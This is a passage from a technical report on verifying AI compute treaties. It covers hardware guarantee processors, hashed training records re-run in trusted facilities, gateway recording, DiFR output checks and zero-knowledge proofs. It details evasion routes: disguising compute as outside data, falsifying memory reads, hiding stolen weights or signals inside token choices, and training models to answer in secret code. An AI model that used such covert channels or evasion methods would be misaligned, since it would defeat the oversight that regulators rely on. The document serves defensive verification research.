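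The count is only as accurate as each interlock's measurement of its own chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using performance counters, reading the programs sent to the chip, or estimating from power draw. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy per operation varies by a factor of two, so power draw would be a poor choice. A chip may also keep working while it sends out a long result. To cover this work, the interlock can declare a small extra allowance in the receipt and stop the transfer if the chip exceeds it.

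By design, the log includes all work that could have contributed to a result, even if it didn't. A chip that served customers for six months and then joined a training run would add those six months of work to the model's total, unless the developer restarted the chip first. The log can also miss work. If a thousand chips each generate one possible answer and only one chip sends its answer on, the log omits the work of the other 999, though it would count all thousand answers if a single chip had generated them and sent on only the best. This matters for reinforcement learning, where developers discard many attempts, so an agreement would have to specify whether discarded work counts.

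### Computing disguised as outside data

A dishonest developer can also hide training compute by restarting the chips. It can train a model with 9×10^25 FLOP, save the weights on an ordinary disk, restart the chips and load the weights as if they were training data. After a second run of the same size, the log shows 9×10^25 FLOP for a model that took 1.8×10^26. An honest developer would load the weights with their signed log, and the count would continue from the earlier total.

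To close this gap, the interlock can hash all data that enters from outside and log the hash and the amount of data. The developer then has to explain each entry. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking its source, and sign the matching hash to confirm that humans produced it. This is the most reliable answer, but it exposes the training data to the auditor. Text generated by another model would need a receipt for the computing that went into it.

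The interlock could avoid this disclosure by accepting data only if its hash had existed for some months. A public blockchain or an auditor's dated record can prove the hash's age without anyone reading the data. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a delay of three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by restarting ten times. This would slow down a race towards very large models, but it is weak protection for the limit itself, since a developer could exceed 10^26 with one restart and a three-month wait. The developer could also use its chips for other work while it waited.

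A developer might also split a run between two groups of chips that pass updates to each other as "outside data". Petrie and Aarne think a delay of seconds could be enough to counter this, because chips in ordinary training exchange updates constantly. Such a delay would do little against DiLoCo, in which groups may exchange updates only about once an hour.

Some data, such as customers' questions, has to enter without an explanation. The interlocks can allow this in small amounts and record the running total. If the training chips could accept 1 gigabyte of unexplained data a month, loading a model of 671 billion weights would take 56 years at one byte per weight. But 1 gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens of text, and text from a forbidden model could pass on some of what that model had learned. Serving chips would need a much larger allowance, since a busy group of 72 can handle more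 than 3 terabytes of text a month.

Even perfect control of incoming data would not reveal what happens to models after they leave. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a system built from several networks, each handling a different kind of question. A developer could train ten such networks with 9×10^25 FLOP each, and each would look like a complete and lawful model. They expect a system made of smaller parts to perform less well than one large model, and suggest setting limits lower to account for this kind of splitting. A regulator could also require developers to report what each model is for and look for many similar runs happening at once, but developers would then disclose some of what the receipts keep private.

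### Declared computation graphs

Checking a rule about training methods or safety tests requires a fuller record than a compute count. The guarantee processors could keep complete logs for a human auditor, or scan for patterns as a power classifier does. Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful about a third method, where the developer declares each operation and the guarantee processor checks the declaration. This produces a computation graph, which records the operations that produced each block of data and the earlier blocks they used. A program can then search the graph to check what the rule covers, such as whether the chips were adjusting a model's weights.

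If the developer declares the whole graph in advance, the guarantee processor can reject a forbidden job before it starts. This works for a fixed calculation, such as serving a standard model, but not for one whose next step depends on the data. DeepSeek's large models, for example, send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and nobody knows which parts until the model runs. Rice's theorem also sets a theoretical limit, because it shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this limit matters for AI chips, which mostly perform simple operations on large tables of numbers.

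Alternatively, the developer can declare each operation as it happens. The log then records what the chips did, so the checker doesn't have to predict anything, but it detects a violation only after the violation has begun. The guarantee processors could limit the damage by checking the log every time the developer saves the weights.

In both cases the guarantee processor must confirm that the chip performed the declared operations. It can do this by recomputing a random part of each result. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes 2×10^12 FLOP, while recomputing one of the 100 million numbers in the answer takes only 20,000. A guarantee processor that recomputes 100 of them does a millionth of the chip's work. If the chip performed a completely different calculation, the first number will almost certainly be wrong. If a cheat falsified only 1 per cent of the numbers,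 the chance of detection is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent,

and after ten such operations it exceeds 99.99 per cent.

This works only if the guarantee processor reads the real contents of the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated owner might intercept the request and supply invented numbers that fit the declaration. The interlock would still have access to the real traffic between chips, so the owner would have to keep the invented numbers consistent with that traffic throughout the run. They list the difficulty of doing this as an open research question.

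No single device could hold the whole graph for a large cluster, because the log would grow too fast. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip runs ten kernels per second (small programs, each applied to a block of data) and that describing each takes 1 kilobyte. That comes to 10 KB/s per chip, or 1 GB/s for 100,000 chips working on the same job. At a million chips, the log would grow by 10 GB/s, faster than a solid-state disk can record it.

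The developer's 10,000 chips would produce 100 MB/s, or 2.5 petabytes over a 290-day run. If each guarantee processor stored only its own chip's share, it would need 250 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The processors would then have to check the graph jointly, each summarising its own part. The compute count is one such summary, which is why it stays small. The assumed rate of ten kernels a second may be too low. Asad and Grunseid's test of confidential computing used about 181 commands in a single step, and a chip that serves customers completes many steps a second. At 1,000 kernels a second, the log would be a hundred times larger, although much of it would be repetitive and easy to compress.

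A restricted programming framework avoids some of these difficulties by limiting what developers can ask the chip to do. For example, it might not allow loops whose length depends on the data, so that every job's computational graph is known in advance. It could also require developers to state a model's size before training it. This should cause few false alarms, but developers would have to rewrite their software, and researchers would be less free to try new methods. Adapting a popular framework such as PyTorch would make the change easier, but PyTorch was not designed to resist a hostile user.

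| Method | When the rule can apply | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Graph declared in advance | Before the job starts | Excludes jobs whose steps depend on the data |
| Graph logged as it runs | During the job | Very large logs; depends on honest readings of memory |
| Restricted framework | Before or during the job | Developers must change how they work |

Petrie and Aarne recommend that research focus mainly on logging the graph as it runs, because this offers more privacy than a human audit and more freedom than a restricted framework. They estimate that developing a language to describe the operations, along with methods to check them, would take about 20 person-years, and that software to translate existing programs into that language would take about four more. A regulator that only wants to limit training compute does not have to wait for this, since counting compute does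 not require the graph.

### The original vision and why its authors relaxed it

In Dalrymple's original vision, every device would enforce a public set of agreed rules by itself, with no verifiers, receipts or register of owners. The vision assumed firmware without bugs and an enclosure that resisted all tampering.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), was still close to this vision. Its devices would mostly enforce rules locally, and would never "phone home" without the owner's permission and review. By April 2025, the same four researchers had decided that early devices could not achieve the full vision.

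A FlexHEG processor cannot detect a user's intent. If a model searches a computer system for security flaws, the computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. The processor could enforce a rule against both uses or neither, so a regulator that wants to allow only repairs needs to know who the user is.

Many safety properties are also too vague for a guarantee processor to check by itself. It can compare a FLOP count or a test score with a limit, but nobody has defined a "safe" model precisely enough to stop a developer from exploiting gaps in the definition. To check such a property, the processor would have to send some information to a person who could judge the model, which would break the promise that nothing leaves the device.

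The most immediate reason for a register is that no new device should be trusted completely. According to Aarne and Petrie, states could do without a register only if the enclosures were perfectly tamper-proof, the devices could block every violation without any need for punishment, and nobody had to worry about chips that lack a flexHEG. They consider this very unlikely when states first rely on the technology. Early devices will therefore need inspections, which require a register.

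Enforced rules might also make an agreement less stable. Aarne and Petrie model two rival states, and give a value of 1 to keeping the agreement. If *W* is the value of winning an unrestricted AI race, *c* is the probability that such a race ends in catastrophe for both, and *p* is the probability that the first state to cheat wins, neither state gains by cheating when

W × (1 − c) × p < 1.

With W = 1.5 and c = 0.1, the agreement holds if *p* is below 0.74. Under a verification agreement, the other state can abandon the limits as soon as it detects cheating, which keeps *p* low. Under enforced rules, the other state's chips stay locked while the cheater gains a lead. The values are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, *p* must be below 0.56. But the problem of locked chips doesn't depend on the exact values, and it is a strong argument against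 relying on enforcement alone.

The revised design lets the owner decide when information leaves the site. A government may demand a certificate, and the developer can read it before handing it over, or refuse and accept the consequences. The paper concludes that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original vision is to use the devices only for verification, and perhaps for commitments that owners choose to make, with no forced updates. The developer with 10,000 chips would then disclose where its devices are, let inspectors examine the enclosures, and send signed answers about its models. This is more than Dalrymple wanted any owner to disclose, but none of the information concerns how a model works.

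### Who may change the rules

AI methods change quickly, so the guarantee processor has to accept new firmware. As with a power classifier, whoever controls the updates could also change what the processor checks, so protecting the developer's secrets depends on securing the update process.

Ordinary devices accept any update that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne would require signatures from *k* out of *n* parties, as with permits for offline licensing, and perhaps more signatures for a completely new set of rules than for a small change to one number. In the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie propose for a treaty, a few major states or blocs act as approvers:

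- All of them must sign any change to the rules.
- Each version expires after a fixed period, such as three months, and the device locks down if the owner has not installed a valid version by then.
- A majority of the approvers can extend the life of the current version.

Requiring unanimous approval stops a coalition from writing rules aimed at one state, but it also gives the most risk-tolerant approver a veto over every new restriction. A supermajority vote would be quicker, but it could let a coalition pass rules that slow down only the chips used by an outvoted state.

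Expiry dates stop owners from keeping old rules indefinitely. But a failed negotiation could then shut down every chip in the scheme, so the approvers need a way to extend the current version. It is hard to choose how many signatures an extension should require. Suppose there are three approvers. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two are required, any two approvers can threaten to let the current version expire unless the third meets their demands.

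Attesting the firmware version would reduce the danger of secret extensions, but a state could still claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and run the old rules on them. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so the approver could not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

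Dalrymple wanted the devices to reject abusive updates. A permanent bottom layer of firmware would check each new set of rules and refuse any that, for example, forced the device to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early devices could do this. Someone would have to define "phoning home" and "backdoor" precisely in a formal language, and the language would have to be flexible enough for rules that nobody has thought of yet. The permanent layer would also have to be correct from the start, because nobody could repair it. The states that could set the rules also might not want to limit themselves.

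Two simpler safeguards each have a weakness. A baseline ruleset is a minimum that no update can take away, such as the right to run any computation on a small, isolated cluster, but any loophole in it is also permanent. A ratchet allows the rules to become looser but never stricter. The approvers can achieve this by making updates voluntary, since owners will install only the updates that benefit them, but then the approvers can't force anyone to fix a security flaw.

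For verification alone, voluntary updates are the better choice. The developer can study the published code of each version and decline any that would reveal too much. The verifier can see from the attestation which version produced an answer and reject answers from versions with known flaws. If the two sides disagree about a new question, they have to negotiate, and neither can change the question in secret.

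### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Building the guarantee processor into AI chips would take longer. They estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Using figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in leading AI development. The whole change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, it would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034.

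This estimate assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing quickly. Nvidia's installed computing power was growing about 2.3-fold a year, and slower growth would keep older chips important for longer. Displaced chips are no longer competitive for training the most advanced models, but they could still be used to break a fixed limit, since an H100 will compute as fast in 2034 as it does now. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a census of existing chips, with a recall to fit some of them with flexHEGs.

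Replacing network cards would be faster. These cards connect the AI chips in a server to the rest of the data centre, so traffic between servers already passes through them. The newest carry up to 100 GB/s and have their own programmable processors and encryption circuits. They are also easier to swap than anything on the chip. Amazon, for example, fits its own cards in Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Petrie and Aarne think a version based on network cards could be in use within two to four years if it proves easy to integrate. They suggest a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. But large cloud companies would have to cooperate, and many have invested in their own custom cards.

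A network card cannot monitor the traffic that chips in the same rack exchange over NVLink. This is a limited problem for a rule on training compute, because a single rack of 72 chips would need decades to reach 10^26 FLOP. Any forbidden run therefore has to use many racks and send data through the cards. The cards could treat each sealed rack as a single unit with one count.

The cards would still need an accurate measurement of how much computation each rack had done. If a card simply counted every chip as running at 10^15 FLOP per second, it would record 1.5×10^26 FLOP for the developer's 174-day run, and a lawful model would fail the check. A card can read the memory of the chips in its server, but that gives the owner more opportunities to supply false data than an interlock on the chip would.

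The prototypes so far have been modest in scope. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept being built from off-the-shelf parts, with open-source hardware and software. It was to cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor, and was not intended to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, a flexHEG prototype used high-resolution power measurements. External measurement of this kind is the easiest to add to existing equipment, but it does not put the guarantee processor on the chip's data path. Researchers can meanwhile develop the checking software on today's confidential-computing systems, since the same logic could later run on a guarantee processor.

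## Hashed training records re-run in a jointly trusted data centre

A guarantee processor checks a computation while it runs, which requires new hardware beside every chip. A verifier could instead repeat part of the work afterwards and compare the results. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes this for large training runs. The developer keeps a full record of each run, and the chips keep just enough evidence to stop the developer from inventing that record later.

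### Snapshots at random times

During a training run, the model's weights sit in the chips' memory for months while they gradually change. Shavit's scheme uses this as follows:

1. At random moments, the firmware on each chip takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and logs a hash of it.
2. The developer saves the training data, the code and regular copies of the weights. Together these form the run's transcript.
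3. The verifier collects the logs from a random sample of chips.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the matching weights and the transcript that explains where they came from.
5. The verifier re-runs parts of the transcript to see whether it is true.

If the developer knew when a snapshot was due, it could load permitted weights just beforehand. Once a hash of forbidden weights has been recorded, the developer cannot pass off different weights as the ones that were hashed.

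The logs need little storage. One snapshot a day from each of the developer's 10,000 chips produces 3.65 million hashes a year, or about 117 megabytes at 32 bytes each. A forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy all the chips for 290 days, so it would produce nearly four-fifths of the year's hashes. A verifier who picked two hashes at random would have a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one from that run.

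### What a re-run proves, and what it exposes

A matching hash shows that certain weights were in a certain chip, but not how much computing produced them. To find out, the verifier divides the run into segments between consecutive saved copies of the weights. For each segment, it loads the first copy, repeats the training steps with the recorded data and code, and checks that the result matches the second copy. If every segment passes, the verifier has checked the whole run from the random starting weights to the finished model, and can add up the computing it took.

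A developer that used 1.2×10^26 FLOP to train a model but declares only half of that has to leave out half of the chain, so at some point the recorded training will not lead from one copy of the weights to the next. The developer could try to build a false transcript that still passes, for example with training data designed to push the weights in the right direction. Shavit left this problem unsolved, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed tests for code and data made for this purpose among the open research challenges. The agreement can at least block the easiest method by requiring the developer to generate its starting weights from a random number that both sides helped to choose, since the "random" weights might otherwise already contain months of secret training.

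Whoever re-runs a segment needs the weights, data, code and training settings, which are almost everything the developer wants to protect. A verifier that re-ran the segment on its own computers could keep a copy of the half-trained model and finish the training itself.

### How many segments to check

The verifier chooses the segments only after the developer has committed to its records, so the developer can't steer it away from the false ones. If a fraction *p* of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is

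1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 1 per cent false and 300 checks, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The result hardly depends on the total number of segments, as long as it is much larger than 300. It depends very much on the false share:

| False share of segments | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost certain | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
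| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

A rule about total compute is easy to check this way because a developer would have to misreport a large amount of compute to gain from lying. To pass off a model of 1.1×10^26 FLOP as one of 9×10^25, it must misreport 2×10^25 FLOP, about 16 per cent of what its fleet can do in a year. Assuming equal segments, 18 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing this. Rules about the content of training are much harder to check. A developer could train on forbidden material in ten segments out of 100,000, and 300 checks would miss all ten 97 per cent of the time.

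Shorter segments make each check cheaper, but the developer then has to save more copies of the weights. Suppose its largest model, which took 6×10^25 FLOP, has 671 billion weights and needs 8 bytes for each to resume training. The verifier re-runs 300 segments on 100 H100-class chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put the price of a 28-terabyte hard drive at about €500, which gives these costs:

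| Segments in the run | Time for 300 checks | Storage for the copies | Cost of the drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 months | 54 petabytes | €1 million |
| 100,000 | 52 days | 540 petabytes | €10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 5 days | 5,400 petabytes | €96 million |

The option in the middle row looks the most practical for a fleet whose chips cost $300 million. The developer could save far fewer copies of the weights if it could recreate the missing ones exactly on request. But ordinary training does not repeat exactly, so the recreated weights would not match their hashes.

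### A data centre that both sides trust

To keep the records private, Shavit already suggested that the two sides set up an air-gapped cluster (one with no connection to the outside world) that both trust. The cluster would re-run the segments and report only whether they passed, much as the information barrier in a warhead inspection shows only a green or red light.

Two 2025 reports make a facility of this kind part of a wider plan. Harack and colleagues propose installing simple, single-purpose recording devices in the developer's data centre and building a separate, "mutually verified" data centre to examine the records. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could with five years of serious effort. This judgment rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret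 work that an agreement has to cover. Baker and colleagues propose small trusted clusters that both sides can physically secure, and list them among the infrastructure that does not yet exist.

The facility can be small because it re-runs only a sample of the training records. The developer needs to know that nothing will leak out, and the verifier needs to know that a false record cannot pass.

The re-run is most accurate on the same model of chip that did the original work, but perhaps neither side fully understands that chip's design. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using the chips without trusting them, and controlling everything that enters and leaves the machine so that a hidden function in a chip could not send out the developer's secrets. The verifier could guard against a chip rigged to approve false records by supplying a second machine of its own, which would stay inside the facility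 and repeat some of the checks.

Both sides should provide guards and inspect the building together before each round of checks. Harack and colleagues consider a neutral site, which would make it harder for either side to tamper with the building between visits. But the developer's records would have to travel there, and some developers would prefer a sealed room on their own premises, even if it required more inspectors. In either place, any storage device that has held the records should be destroyed before it leaves.

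The power supply needs similar care because a machine can send signals by varying how much electricity it draws. Cankaya and colleagues list power lines, radio emissions and heat among the channels that network equipment cannot block. Batteries between the grid and the machines could keep the draw from the grid steady. They would also let a check continue for a while if the host country cut the power.

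If the facility gives one pass-or-fail verdict for each batch of 300 segments, four times a year, the verifier learns at most four bits a year. Separate verdicts on the 300 segments would reveal much more, especially if the verifier had chosen the segments to test a theory about the developer's methods. A joint coin flip prevents the verifier from choosing them. Each side commits to a secret random number, both reveal their numbers, and a public formula combines the two to select the segments, so neither side can control the selection. The facility should also publish its verdicts on fixed dates, because the length of a re-run reveals something about the size of the model.

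A failed batch is harder to handle because the verifier will want to know what went wrong. The two sides could agree beforehand that the facility will re-run the suspect segment with closer measurements, and that human inspectors may see the records only if the segment fails again.

### Recording the traffic instead of the memory

Shavit's snapshots depend on firmware inside a closed chip. Network recording avoids that by collecting evidence from the cables. Baker and colleagues describe taps between the chips, which could show the computation itself but would have to handle enormous flows of data. Cankaya and colleagues instead put a recorder, which they call a Secure Gateway Device, where the data centre connects to the outside world. It works like this:

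1. Outside traffic reaches the data centre encrypted. The developer's equipment decrypts it and passes it to the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, such as freely chosen port numbers. The replacements come from joint coin flips.
3. It holds the packets briefly and sends them on at fixed times, so that the gaps between them carry no message.
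4. It hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier on a separate optical fibre.
5. A passive splitter on that fibre, which only divides the light, gives the developer a copy. The developer can then confirm that nothing but hashes reached the verifier.
6. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The developer sends the matching requests and answers to the trusted facility, which runs the declared model again and checks that it would have produced the same traffic.

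Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes, and the developer supplies another that controls when the hashes leave, so the verifier's processor can't leak information through their timing. Each side monitors the other's processor through splitters.

Each hash must cover enough text that a verifier can't guess the contents. A language model typically chooses from about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash all of them in advance and recognise a packet that contains a single token. Longer passages are harder to guess, but text is predictable, which reduces the number of passages a verifier must try. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, a specialised chip could try every plausible passage of almost seven tokens in a month. Cankaya and colleagues recommend at least ten tokens per message, or one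 hash for every hundred packets.

Storing the output is affordable. By one calculation, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, would send out at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The total is this large because the usual format wraps every token in about 200 bytes. Drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of such a data centre. At the same rate, drives for the example's 6,000 serving chips would cost about €1.4 million.

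A gateway cannot detect a secret training run that stays inside the data centre. It is meant to make such a run useless, because the developer can't take the finished weights out or serve customers with them without creating traffic that the declared model would not have produced. This is weaker than proving that no forbidden run took place. A developer could still use the secret model inside the data centre and send out a short but valuable result.

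To rule out a hidden run, the verifier needs compute accounting, which checks that confirmed jobs account for the fleet's full capacity. The developer might claim that inefficient software made its jobs take longer, so the verifier needs its own estimate of how long each job should take. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared compute total with readings from power meters and similar sensors. Re-running the jobs in the trusted data centre and timing them would probably be more accurate, because power draw only loosely limits how much hidden work is possible.

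The design exists only on paper so far. Cankaya and colleagues say it still needs testing, though engineers already use its separate parts in stock exchanges and military networks. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Why honest re-runs disagree

A re-run is harder to judge because the same program often gives different numbers on AI chips. Computers round after each addition, so the result can change when the additions happen in a different order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, for a total of 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

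AI chips add thousands of numbers at a time, and their software chooses the order for speed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the order can depend on how many other requests the chip is handling, the type of chip and the software version. In some models, the other requests also affect which part of the network processes a token. In a test cited in the paper, a model with 235 billion weights received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although the most likely token was always chosen.

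In training, rounding differences feed into the next step and can grow, so a short segment is easier to compare than a long one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for checking fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). AFTUNE first uses hashes to confirm that nobody has changed the stored records. It then re-runs small regions of the computation inside a protected environment and accepts results that differ from the records only by rounding. The regions are small because a protected environment has limited resources.

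This tolerance gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. If it is too loose, they can change the weights slightly in every segment or hide data in the numbers that the verifier ignores, but if it is too tight, honest developers fail the check.

Removing the differences would be better than tolerating them. Cankaya and colleagues report that serving a model already gives identical results when the chips, software and grouping of requests are the same. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software for its V4 model that gives the same result however the chip groups the requests, supposedly with little loss of speed. A facility with identical chips could then require an exact match, but the developer would have to log every software version, random seed and grouping of requests, and could not replace its chips without notice.

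### Tests on models that serve text

A verifier can check a language model's answers even though the model usually picks each token partly at random. A formula generates the randomness from a number called the seed, so if the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they should get nearly the same text. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly.

Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how serious each mismatch is. The model gives every possible token *i* a score ℓ_i, and the seed supplies a random number g_i for each. With the temperature T, a setting that controls how much chance matters, the model picks the token with the highest value of

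z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i.

Suppose the verifier calculates scores of 5.20 for "cat", 5.19 for "dog" and 2.00 for "rug". If the provider's output is "dog", the gap from the top score is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the output is "rug", the gap is 3.20, which is too large for rounding to explain. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

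The team tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups per model. They set the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent and looked for small departures from the declared set-up:

| Departure from the declared set-up | Tokens needed to detect it reliably |
|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 100–500 |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 |
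| The model's working memory stored in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand on matching hardware |

The 4-bit test matters for compute accounting as well as for customers. A model with 4-bit weights takes less compute to run, so a developer that declared the 16-bit version but ran the 4-bit one could use the time it saved for undeclared work.

Results were weaker when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on A100s and H200s, the standard score could not reliably detect the change in temperature, but a different way of combining the gaps restored most of the performance. One popular software package produced differences about as large as those from the 8-bit memory, so the team left it out of their main results for this model. The parties to an agreement would similarly have to decide which software counts as honest.

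A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. The fingerprints show that the declared model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. A cheat could write any message, run it through the declared model and submit genuine fingerprints, so the seed is essential for catching hidden messages.

Checking an answer is faster than generating it, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all of its tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues say checking is often three to five times as fast. At that speed, re-checking 1 per cent of the answers from 6,000 serving chips would take the equivalent of 12 to 20 chips. The verifier needs the model's weights, so a secret model has to be checked inside the trusted facility. The experiments do not cover speculative decoding, a common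 technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to approve.

The false-alarm rate is a more serious problem for a treaty. If it were 1 per cent per check, 300 checks on an entirely honest developer would produce at least one false alarm 95 per cent of the time, by the same calculation that made 300 checks enough to catch a developer with 1 per cent false records. At 0.01 per cent per check, the chance of any false alarm in 300 checks falls to about 3 per cent. Longer samples of text would help to reduce the rate, and serving produces plenty of tokens to sample.

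### How much can hide inside the tolerance

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used the same idea to detect theft of a model's weights. In their scenario, an attacker who controls a company's serving computers hides the weights in the model's answers by choosing tokens that encode them. A separate server re-runs the answers with the same random seed and flags tokens that the model was unlikely to choose. They tested the method on four open models with between 3 and 30 billion weights.

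On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left an attacker less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity for hidden data. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about one terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent, which Cankaya and colleagues use. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) examines tests that a monitor can consult continuously without false alarms building up, which matters for a check that runs all year.

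A compliance check faces the same kind of hidden message, but here the suspect is the developer, who controls far more traffic. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5 per cent into about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips serving at full capacity, the developer could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. With the example's 6,000 serving chips, it could leak about 1.2 megabits per second, enough to move a forbidden model of 671 billion weights in 52 days at one byte per weight. These are worst cases, because the developer would have to control every answer without its customers noticing. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a kilobit a day from the larger cluster.

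*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests reducing the hidden capacity to below 0.01 per cent to stop a developer from secretly generating answers for reinforcement learning and sending them out past the network taps. That is about fifty times lower than the result for Qwen3-30B-A3B, if the two percentages measure the same thing. Exact re-runs look like the most plausible way to reach that target.

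Even exact re-runs can miss cheating by the developer. Rinberg and colleagues point out that their scheme offers no protection if the model is meant to reveal its weights. A thief who breaks into a server can't change what the company's model is meant to do, but a dishonest developer could train its declared model to answer certain requests in a secret code, and every re-run would match. To catch this, the facility would have to examine the declared model's behaviour as well as re-run it.

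### Chips and cables outside the record

These records cover only known chips and connections. Shavit's plan therefore includes monitoring the supply chain, so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked chips. At the ordinary rate, 2,000 unregistered H100-class chips would need about four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so losing track of a few crates of chips matters less than failing to detect a hidden data centre.

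Network devices can't detect a hidden data centre, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem out of their design. Baker and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, none of which needs the developer's training records. These methods also help find hidden cables, because somebody has to install them. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train one model across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, the registry and the recorders would have to cover small data centres too.

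### Disclosing records late

Hashes taken on the day of the work make later changes to the records detectable, so the developer can wait before handing anything over. A year later, its training methods may be worth much less to a rival, and a leak from the trusted facility would do less damage. But waiting also delays the verifier's checks. The developer's fleet could finish a forbidden run in 290 days, before anyone examined the first segment.

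As with permit renewals, a lower threshold can make up for some of the delay. The fleet can perform 3.1×10^25 FLOP in three months. If the records show that no model was above 6.9×10^25 FLOP three months ago, none can have exceeded 10^26 since, provided the developer had no other chips. The developer's largest model, at 6×10^25 FLOP, would pass the check. With a six-month delay, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7×10^25 FLOP, and the same lawful model would fail. The fleet needs about 116 days to perform the 4×10^25 FLOP that separate this model from 10^26, so a delay of nearly four months is the longest this developer could accept without reducing its plans.

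Delay also means storing records for longer, which gives drives more time to fail and lose them. The agreement needs to specify how many records can be missing, because a developer could deliberately lose records that would reveal a violation. If the verifier accepts 1 per cent missing, it must assume that all of that 1 per cent was hidden work. For this fleet, that is about 1.3×10^24 FLOP a year, which is too little to matter for a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

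### What could be ready soonest

In their 2024 survey of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often replace them. Baker and colleagues similarly consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the most readily available methods, and expect technical checks to remain open to evasion without much more research.

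Re-running could start in a simple form, with inspectors watching the developer repeat a few randomly chosen training segments on its own premises. The inspectors would first examine the machines and disconnect them from the network, and they would leave with only the result. This needs no new chips or gateway, but the developer has to let inspectors into the room, and the check relies on them to notice a rigged machine. A domestic regulator could probably arrange it within months, while rival states would have more reason to wait for a facility they had built together.

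## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and inference

To re-run a training segment, a machine or an inspector has to read the developer's weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The developer does the heavy computing on its own premises and sends the verifier a proof file that an ordinary computer can check. An honest developer can always produce a proof that passes, a dishonest one has a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

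### From a training run to a single proof

A proof that committed weights came from committed data takes five steps:

1. The developer publishes commitments to its training data and starting weights, each mixed with a secret random number to prevent guessing.
2. Software rewrites one training step as a long list of equations, called constraints, in whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as hours wrap around on a clock.
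3. The developer runs the step and keeps every intermediate value.
4. It proves that these values satisfy all the equations, and commits to the new weights.
5. The next step starts from those weights, and its proof also confirms that the previous proof was valid. The last proof therefore covers the whole run.

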